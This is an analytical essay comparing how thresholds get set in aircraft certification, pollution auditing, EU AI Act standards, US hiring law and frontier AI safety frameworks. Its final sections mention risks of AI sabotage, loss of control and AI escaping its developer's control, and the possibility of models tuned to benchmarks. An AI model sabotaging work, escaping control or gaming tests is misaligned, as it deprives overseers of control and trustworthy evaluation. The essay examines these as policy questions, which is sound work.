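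Democratic staff wrote this report for a Democratic chairman who was promoting a bill to change the system, so its harsh language calls for some caution. Its evidence is harder to dismiss, because the 18-month investigation drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The inspector general, who is on neither party's staff, also concluded in February 2021 that Boeing's unit lacked adequate independence.

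In December 2020, staff of a Republican-led Senate committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced a simulator test the FAA was running to measure pilots' reaction times before it let the MAX fly again. At least one FAA pilot appeared to have been complicit. Having the regulator run a test instead of the company evidently doesn't protect the test if the company can still influence the people running it.

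The special committee viewed delegation more favourably. Elaine Chao, President Trump's transportation secretary, set up the committee in 2019 as an independent panel of aviation and safety experts. It found delegation appropriate and effective, and recommended that the FAA keep it but make the companies' units completely independent in their certification work. It also concluded that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made the plane safer.

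This committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory" and said its job was not to find fault. It reported in January 2020, eight months before the House committee published the email about the ten-second test. This committee was well placed to judge how delegation usually works, but not to discover what a company had kept from the regulator.

The main statistic behind the special committee's praise for the system is the death rate on US airlines, which fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019. With about a billion passengers a year, the 2019 rate means roughly six deaths. But it leaves out the 346 people who died on the two MAX flights that fiscal year, because they were flying on foreign airlines.

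Still, the special committee's basic point is reasonable. The FAA office that mainly oversees Boeing's airliners had about 40 employees in 2021, too few to repeat all of the company's engineering work. The FAA also made a serious misjudgement. After the first crash, it estimated that the unmodified MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the level it considers acceptable, and around 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. It decided that reminding pilots about emergency procedures would reduce the risk enough until July 2019, but the second crash happened in March of that year.

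### Delegation since the crashes

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law bans interference with members of a company's certification unit, including putting undue pressure on them and assigning them work unrelated to certification. It requires manufacturers to adopt formal safety management systems. It also repeals parts of a 2018 law that had required the FAA to make full use of delegation.

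Another provision bars the FAA from delegating certification work on safety-critical design features until it has reviewed and verified every assumption about how people will behave, according to a letter from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). Had this rule applied to the MAX, the FAA would have had to check whether pilots really respond in four seconds, but only if it had recognised MCAS as safety-critical. The rule therefore depends on correct classification, and Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical.

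Cantwell wrote to the FAA in April 2025, shortly before Boeing's authorisation was due for renewal. She cited an inspector general's report from October 2024, which found that Boeing had sent the FAA 34 allegations of undue pressure. A high number could partly reflect better reporting, but an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's system still left room for retaliation against members of the unit. The FAA renewed the authorisation in May 2025 for three years. It had also renewed it for three years in 2022, instead of the standard five, so that it could check for improvements.

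Most of the later news concerned *airworthiness certificates*, which confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. The FAA (2025) let Boeing issue some of them again from 29 September 2025, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) let Boeing issue all of them from 20 July 2026, because Boeing and the agency had made comparable findings about production quality. As Airways points out, this did not give Boeing the power to certify aircraft designs.

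Alternating weeks was a sensible way to compare the two sets of inspectors, but it was a weak test of Boeing's independence. Boeing knew the result would help decide whether it got its powers back, so it had good reason to be careful during those months. The FAA's announcement gives no figures. In August 2023, FAA officials had asked to return the same authority to Boeing, saying that quality was improving. The inspector general later found that the agency's data had shown a decline. A panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024, before senior officials had decided on the request.

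There is a real argument for delegating this work. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that FAA head Bryan Bedford said inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production. A fault may be easier to correct on the assembly line than in a finished aircraft.

The FAA has kept closer control over design, where the four-second assumption caused harm. When it approved the MAX-7, a new version of the aircraft, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It had also required changes to the flight-control software and the warnings that pilots receive. This degree of scrutiny slows approval, which took almost a decade for the MAX-7.

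### Is an outside tester more independent?

An outside laboratory has no product of its own to sell, but it needs customers. Morgner and Benenson, citing Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) and Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017), report that vendors often prefer lenient laboratories. A strict laboratory may delay a product's release and lose the customer to a more lenient one. This supports the critics of Common Criteria.

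Morgner and Benenson also warn against letting an industry body supervise the laboratories, because such a body also wants products on the market quickly. They recommend an independent supervisor, precise test procedures, and penalties for laboratories that don't follow them.

Much stronger evidence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a breach risked losing a client.

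The experiment covered 473 factories and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had several parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers measured some of the same emissions again, without warning the auditors which ones they would check.
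- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be very unlikely if the auditors had reported honestly.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, which suggests the old reports were wrong because of incentives rather than a lack of skill. In response, factories cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters.

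The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might achieve little without the repeat measurements, for example. A government that copied only the cheapest change might not get the same result.

### Could the Gujarat system work for AI?

A regulator could adapt it to the melanoma app. The regulator would charge providers a fee, use the money to pay auditors, and randomly assign each app an auditor from a list of qualified ones. It would then retest some of the apps on photographs that neither the provider nor the first auditor had seen. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that needs an outside assessment may choose its notified body. Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets would give companies the same choice.

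The photographs used in the retests would have to stay secret. A provider that knew them could adjust its model to them, much as Volkswagen adjusted its cars to a published test. A regulator could publish the method and the pass mark but withhold the photographs and replace them regularly.

Some features of the Gujarat audits would be hard to reproduce in audits of AI. Two competent auditors could give the same AI system different scores because they chose different metrics or patients, whereas two teams measuring the same chimney can expect similar readings. Auditors of AI may also need the company's cooperation to get access to the model and its data. Random assignment works only if enough auditors understand the product, and an expert on credit scoring may be unable to evaluate a system that detects skin cancer.

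The most important difference is that Gujarat already had a legal limit for particulates, set by a public body, so the auditors only had to report emissions truthfully. If each factory had set its own limit, even honest auditors would have reported hardly any breaches. The provider of the melanoma app may have chosen its own pass mark. If it requires the app to catch 50% of melanomas, system B, which catches 60%, passes, and an honest auditor will confirm the result. Changing who picks and pays the tester can correct a false measurement, but it leaves a lenient threshold in place unless someone also publishes or debates it.

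## Who decides what "accurate" and "fair" mean under the EU AI Act and in hiring?

Standards bodies or regulators can set the threshold instead of companies. EU legislators expected standards bodies to define phrases in the AI Act such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", so that each provider would not have to invent its own definition. For hiring, US agencies published a numerical threshold in 1978 for judging whether an employer's selection test may be discriminatory.

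The AI Act treats fairness mostly as a question of bias. Under Article 10, providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it, using practices "appropriate" to the system's purpose. In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) point out that this leaves difficult questions, including how to assess bias, to bodies with mainly technical expertise.

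### From the Act to the CE mark

The route from these words to a product on sale has six steps:

1. Legislators write "essential requirements" into the Act, such as the one on accuracy, and leave out the technical details.
2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, for standards that cover those requirements.
3. JTC 21, a joint committee of the two organisations, drafts each standard. Anyone may comment on the draft during a public enquiry, and then the national standards bodies vote on it.
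4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities must start by assuming that its product meets the requirements the standard covers.
6. In most cases the provider then assesses its own product, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which lets it sell the product throughout the EU.

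The European Commission described its part in this process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the Act to the experts and comment on drafts, but they don't vote or write the text. If a standard fits the law and the Commission's request, the Commission may not interfere with its technical content. After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

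Providers do not have to follow the standards, but a provider that ignores them has to prove by other means that its product complies, which is harder and more expensive. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) concludes that companies can hardly avoid the standards if they want to stay competitive. Providers of certain high-risk systems have a further incentive to apply harmonised standards, because doing so lets them skip an outside assessment.

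The EU has used this method for physical products since 1985, on the understanding that legislators make the political decisions and standards bodies make the technical ones. The Commission's guidance gives the maximum level of a hazard to which people may be exposed as an example of a decision for legislators. EU law on recreational boats, for instance, sets noise limits in decibels. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) contrasts these limits with the draft AI Act, which left the acceptable level of risk to standards bodies and providers. The final Act also left the acceptable level of accuracy to them.

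Legislators had a partial excuse for not setting error limits in the Act. It covers uses from exam marking to border control, and no single error rate would suit them all, whereas boat noise has one obvious unit of measurement. Legislators could still have set limits for a few uses where errors are easy to count, or told the Commission to do so.

### Who sits on the committee?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that opposes corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other websites for its report *Bias baked in* (2025) and found 143 people who appeared to take part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft had four current employees on the committee. The count is incomplete because it covers only people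 whose role could be found online, and the Commission put the total at more than 200.

The Commission has given two different accounts of the committee's balance. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still made up the majority. In its 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it cited an internal questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, but it did not give the number of respondents. The membership may have changed, or the two counts may have used different categories, since a self-employed consultant could be listed as an "independent" in one and a consultant in the other. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without a list of the experts' employers, and the Commission says that even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed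 each expert.

Influence is also hard to judge from a headcount. Experts join through a national standards body, which charges a membership fee, and they typically pay for their own travel. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. That is a single anecdote, but a former employee of the European consumer organisation BEUC described much the same thing. By contrast, an expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. Small companies have trouble too. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which drew on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, also reported unequal participation.

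The national bodies cast the votes, and civil society has a weaker presence on them than on the joint committee. On the Dutch committee on AI, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and on the British one, only two of the 89 came from civil society. Four European organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have a legal right to take part in drafting but cannot vote. The EU helps fund them, giving the European Trade Union Confederation, for example, an average of €366,000 a year for all its work on standards.

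Still, these groups have some power. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management. Adam Leon Smith, in a newsletter on the delays, describes JTC 21 as unusually large and diverse for a European standards committee. And a committee without AI companies would have few members who had tested a commercial AI system. Many of the people who choose the numbers in a standard work for companies that will have to meet them. That is a reason to look closely at those numbers, but it doesn't prove that the standard is lenient.

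### When the committee decides

A committee can settle a question of values when it defines a term. The best-documented example is the word "risk", which in ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, means risk to the organisation using the standard, while in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who worked on both the international and the European standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit, and that large technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission judged the international standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 started work on its own text after more than a year's delay.

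This case shows that the danger is real, but also that the Commission's supervision can work. The Commission could object because it could compare the standard with the Act's definition of risk. It would find it harder to object to a lenient error limit, because the Act sets no figure to compare the limit with.

The committee had hardly begun to make decisions about bias. Davis and Schmidt examined two documents that JTC 21 had approved by mid-2025, one on data quality and one on treating unwanted bias, and found that neither directly addresses what bias is or how to reduce it. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, who led the working group, outlined a further draft on bias. The outline includes the line "Measures of bias (help welcomed)". Asking for help is sensible and perhaps routine, but the choice of measure can determine whether a hiring tool counts as biased, and here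 it was open to whichever volunteers came forward.

### When the committee leaves it to the provider

A standard can also prescribe a procedure and let the provider set the pass mark, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to do. There is more evidence for this than for a committee setting the pass mark itself. JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus more on processes than on outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the drafting, warned that a company could carry out every required step against bias and still sell a harmful system.

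Because sectors differ, Bisconti and Galisai propose that the general standard define the tests and that a separate "profile" for each sector set the pass marks. A profile for clinical software might fix the minimum share of sick patients that a system must detect and the minimum share of healthy ones that it must clear. Companies would then no longer choose these numbers. But another committee would have to write each profile, with the same problems of membership, and JTC 21 has yet to finish most of the general standards.

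The Commission's rules make it difficult to put a number in a general standard. Under its checklist for reviewing standards, the wording must be clear and leave no room for arbitrary choices, and drafters must avoid interpreting the law. Requiring a melanoma app to catch 95% of melanomas would mean interpreting the word "appropriate", while giving no figure would leave room for arbitrary choice. Davis and Schmidt see a similar dilemma for bias, where a standard may be too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of systems it covers. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, the level of detail of the technical requirements was one of the main problems it found.

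University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises a proposal by Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant. They want the Commission to take over drafting standards where a provider's interests conflict with other people's or the subject is politically contested. CEN and CENELEC would keep standards that mainly make products work together or protect health and safety. Article 41 of the Act already allows the Commission to write its own rules, known as *common specifications*. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

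The dividing line would be hard to draw. A melanoma app is a health product, so it might stay with CEN and CENELEC, even though its threshold trades off the interests of patients who have cancer against those of patients who don't. Like the committee, the Commission would struggle to find one figure for many uses. The Commission's advantage is that voters have at least some indirect control over it.

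### What may the public read?

National standards bodies sell European standards, and until recently people had no clear right to read them for free. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of several harmonised standards and went to court when it refused. They lost in the EU's General Court but won on appeal in the Court of Justice on 5 March 2024.

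The 2024 judgment built on the *James Elliott Construction* case of 2016, in which, as Gornet and Maxwell explain, the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. In 2024 the Court reasoned that people should have free access to the law, so there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of it. The Commission therefore has to release them on request.

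Once the Commission has cited the standard on accuracy, a patients' group will therefore be able to obtain it and see whether it contains a pass mark. If the standard only requires providers to choose their own, the group won't learn what any provider chose, because the judgment covers standards and not the technical files that companies keep.

The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the right of access doesn't extend to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It also says that releasing those would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied that the Court had taken no position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants.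 The Commission's reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

A group that sees only the final text sees it too late to influence the decision. The public enquiry partly makes up for this by letting people comment on a complete draft. According to the AI Standards Hub, before the first drafts reached that stage, anyone who wanted a clear picture needed access to committee meetings or had to piece one together from minutes and draft work programmes. Even during an enquiry, readers see the number in the draft but not the alternatives the committee rejected or who argued for them.

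Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, wants the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, so that the public can see who the experts work for and consultants have to name their clients. The Commission objects that members of its expert groups must have no conflict of interest, so the same rules would exclude every company that provides AI and deprive the committee of their knowledge. That is a good argument against excluding those companies, but not against naming them. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to act on transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply.

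### Late standards and later deadlines

The delays go back to the first request. The dates here come mainly from European Parliament Research.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and moves the deadline to August 2025 |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
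| October 2025 | They adopt faster procedures and aim for the last quarter of 2026 |
| October 2026 | They publish the first of the standards, on quality management, with the rest still in development |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin to apply to the uses listed in the Act, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin to apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices |

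The one existing standard covers how a provider organises its work, so it doesn't specify how accurate a system has to be. Publishing a standard doesn't by itself create a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard before submitting its reference to the Official Journal.

The effort to develop the standards faster also reduced the number of people drafting them. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two organisations asked JTC 21 to let a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that these drafts cover subjects such as datasets and bias, and that critics think a smaller group weakens the principle of consensus. Outsiders can still object during the public enquiry,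 but to a text that fewer people have shaped.

EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 partly because the standards were missing. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they only bought time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory fears that the standards will demand too little. Both could be right about different providers, since a vague requirement may burden cautious companies but have little effect on careless ones.

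### Do providers' documents become the meaning of the law?

Companies have to design and test their products before the standards are ready. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026) argues that they are in effect setting the standards themselves. Suppose a government agency uses AI to look for fraud in benefit claims. No standard gives an acceptable rate of false accusations, so the agency or its supplier chooses one and records its reasons. Some years later, the system has accused innocent people and a court has to decide whether it complied with the law. The judges have no official figure to apply, so they turn to those written reasons. If they accept the reasoning, later companies will copy it, and the chosen rate will in practice define what the Act requires.

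This is a prediction, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 and no court has yet had to make such a decision. There is reason to doubt the last step, since a provider's own document gives it no presumption of conformity. Without a harmonised standard to rely on, the provider has to show that its approach satisfies the Act, and a judge can hear independent experts and find that it doesn't. The document is evidence of what the company did and why, so it could count against the company, for instance by showing that its engineers knew about a high rate of false accusations and accepted it.

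The article's main historical example fits only part of its argument. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The article's claim that a published limit on errors might have forced a correction before so many people suffered is plausible. But the affair became a national scandal, and the authority's own view of acceptable error did not become the accepted meaning of the law.

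Providers' collective choices could become the legal benchmark in a less direct way. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the draft Act tied accuracy to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If 20 companies sell melanoma apps and all accept a recall of about 80%, a market surveillance authority may start to treat 80% as normal. A company that reached 80% would then look reasonable, much as US companies can cite an industry standard to show that they took care.

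Most disputes will also never reach a judge, because people a system wrongly rejects may never learn that it had a threshold. For them, the provider's document is final, even if a court would have overruled it.

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, so private experts would have written the standards even if every deadline had been met. The article nevertheless treats the missing standards as work that public bodies were supposed to do. Canada's legislators tried a more public form of delegation with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, which would have let a government department fill in the details by regulation. The bill died in 2025 after critics from industry, unions and civil society objected that they couldn't judge a law whose actual rules didn't exist yet. The EU adopted Article 15 even though the same objection applies to it.

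### The four-fifths rule in US hiring

In US hiring law, public agencies did choose a number. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination in employment by race, sex and some other characteristics. It also bans tests that are applied to everyone alike but reject far more people from one group, unless the employer can justify them. The statute does not specify how large the difference must be, but four federal agencies set a figure in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

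Their answer is the *four-fifths rule*. An employer divides the share of applicants selected from one group by the share selected from the group with the highest rate. If the result is below 0.8, the agencies will generally treat it as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that the test disadvantages that group. Suppose a test selects 60% of men and 45% of women:

0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

This is below 0.8, so the test fails. If 100 women applied, it would have passed by selecting three more of them, for a rate of 48%.

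A test with a ratio below 0.8 can still be legal, but the employer should be ready to show that it measures something the job requires. The guidelines set out what kinds of study can show this. They also allow the agencies to act when the ratio is above 0.8 if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

These exceptions are necessary because a ratio does not reflect the number of applicants. If 20 men and 20 women apply, and a test gives each applicant a 50% chance of selection, the ratio will fall below 0.8 about 46% of the time by luck. At a very large company, a test could select 6,000 of 10,000 men and 4,900 of 10,000 women and pass with a ratio of 0.82, even though it selected 1,100 fewer women.

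The choice of 0.8 is a value judgement, as 0.7 or 0.9 would have been. But unlike the settings in Uber's software, the threshold is public, so an applicant, a union or a rival expert can look it up, calculate the ratio and argue that the agencies got it wrong.

### What the rule leaves open for AI tools

The agencies wrote the guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests, which people pass or fail. Many AI hiring tools give each applicant a score instead, and the employer chooses the cutoff. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer interviews everyone above a certain score. The figures below are invented.

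| Minimum score for an interview | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 70 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |

The tool and the applicants are the same in every row, but the tool passes only at the lowest setting. A vendor could truthfully advertise a ratio of 0.88, while an employer with few vacancies could use the tool at a setting of 0.8 and select women at half the rate of men. The four-fifths rule sets a minimum ratio but does not specify whether the vendor or the employer should choose the setting at which to measure it.

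The rule also doesn't measure whether the tool selects the qualified applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are well qualified, and a tool selects 50 people from each group. It passes with a ratio of 1, even if it selects 45 of the qualified men and only 30 of the qualified women, wrongly rejecting five men and 20 women. An engineer would approve this tool if they measured fairness by selection rates, but not if they measured it by errors. In the EU, where no harmonised standard on bias exists yet, the provider would have to decide which measure to use.

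Employers also need the study the guidelines call for, showing that a test predicts performance in the job. Such a study is fairly simple for a typing test but harder for a model that combines hundreds of details from a CV. The model also changes whenever the vendor retrains it, so a study of last year's version may be weak evidence about this year's. According to Just Security, neither Congress nor the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency in this field, has done for machine learning what the 1978 guidelines did for paper tests. The EEOC published a short document in 2023 on applying the four-fifths rule to software, but removed it from its website in January 2025.

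### How much legal force does the rule have?

The four-fifths rule has never bound courts as a statute does. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor described it as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. Judges often use tests of statistical significance as well, or instead. The broader ban on unjustified adverse impact is more secure because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

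In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which tells federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing that ban in cases based on unequal results without proof of intent. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue. In 2026 Just Security still described employers with AI tools as working under the 1978 framework. But an applicant who sues alone has to get the selection figures from the employer and pay experts to analyse them, work that a federal investigator might once have done. The agencies can also rewrite or withdraw the guidelines without a vote in Congress, because they adopted them without one.

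## How far do the developers of the most capable AI set their own limits?

A rejected job applicant can at least look up the agencies' figure of 0.8. No public body in the United States or the EU has set a comparable figure for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each developer writes its own *safety framework*, which involves four choices:

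- which capabilities are dangerous, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon
- which tests show whether a model has them
- what result means that the model needs stronger safeguards
- how much risk is acceptable once the safeguards are in place

Frontier developers are trying to prevent disasters that have never happened, so unlike the engineers behind a melanoma app, they have no past cases from which to judge whether a limit is too lenient. If it is, the harm could reach people who have never used the product.

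Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, shows how much the wording can leave open. It covers four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and AI that automates research. On weapons, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Someone has to decide what "significantly" means, as with "appropriate" in the EU's AI Act. The policy acknowledges that two developers could have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

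### What the law decides

Lawmakers built on frameworks that companies had already written. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

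| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which dangers count | The law defines "catastrophic risk" | The law, in similar terms | The code lists four; the developer looks for others |
| Which tests to use | The developer | The developer | The developer, often with outside evaluators |
| What result triggers safeguards | The developer | The developer | The developer, but the level must be measurable |
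| How much risk is acceptable | The developer | The developer | The developer, with reasons |
| What the public sees | The framework and a report on each new model | The framework | A summary, where needed to deal with the risk |
| What an authority sees | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | Serious incidents within 72 hours | The full framework and a report on each model |

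SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a framework, according to the bill summary hosted by CalMatters. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, as BillTrack50 notes. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

California made one of the four choices, at least in part. Its law counts a risk as catastrophic if an AI model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, in ways such as helping to create a weapon or escaping its developer's control. That definition sets the size of the harm but no limit on its probability. A developer could accept a one in 1,000 chance of such harm or insist on one in a million, and either could be consistent with the law as long as the developer described its approach.

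The duty to implement the framework gives the framework some legal force, because the state can seek a fine from a company that breaks its own rules. But the company can change those rules, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's, it requires developers to explain how they set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, report that the law also gives a new state office the power to make rules. The office might eventually narrow developers' discretion, depending on how far that power extends. Before the law was final, legislators cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with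 California* explains. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

The EU code requires more. A developer that signs it must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also explain to the Commission's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office can therefore challenge a lenient threshold, which is hardly possible under California's arrangement, but its discussion with the developer may never become public.

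### One threshold, from wording to decision

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusual because it contains a number. The company worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that all the other dangers develop very quickly. It considers the threshold crossed in either of two cases:

1. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
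2. AI capabilities are improving, or are about to improve, at double the earlier rate, and it is plausible that automation is a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

"Double the rate" means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, which is a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. The policy compares the current rate with the rate Anthropic would expect, and with the fastest rate Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

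One of the main measurements is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into a single score. If the score starts rising twice as fast, that is evidence for the second case.

In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged in a published risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

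METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. In September, Anthropic maintained that it had not crossed the threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, states that internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". On 9 November the company released two versions of a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and reached the same decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed that decision, partly because METR had just published a new estimate of about 1.9.

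The two sides mainly disagree about the second case. METR (2026) judged it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but called the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers.

### What would another reasonable choice have changed?

METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Several choices about how to use such a figure could have reversed the verdict.

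The number itself is one of these choices. Nothing special happens at two, and a company that chose 1.5 as its early warning would probably have crossed it. Another choice is how to treat uncertainty, which also decided whether the imaginary melanoma app passed its test. A best estimate of 1.9 falls short if the estimate has to reach two, but the same data trigger the threshold if the company has to act unless it can rule out a doubling.

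Anthropic used to accept a burden of proof closer to that of the second rule. Its October 2024 policy required "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. The thresholds were different then, but nobody could make that case today for a limit of two when the interval extends to 2.8. Under the current policy, this threshold counts as crossed only if the company determines that it has been.

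METR's estimate drops to 1.4 if it includes models from all developers, and other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would explain the lower figure.

The word "attributable" can also be read in more than one way. The policy requires the overall rate to double and automation to be a plausible, substantial cause. The system card's shorter phrase could mean that AI has to produce the whole doubling by itself, which would be a stricter test. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall rate is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

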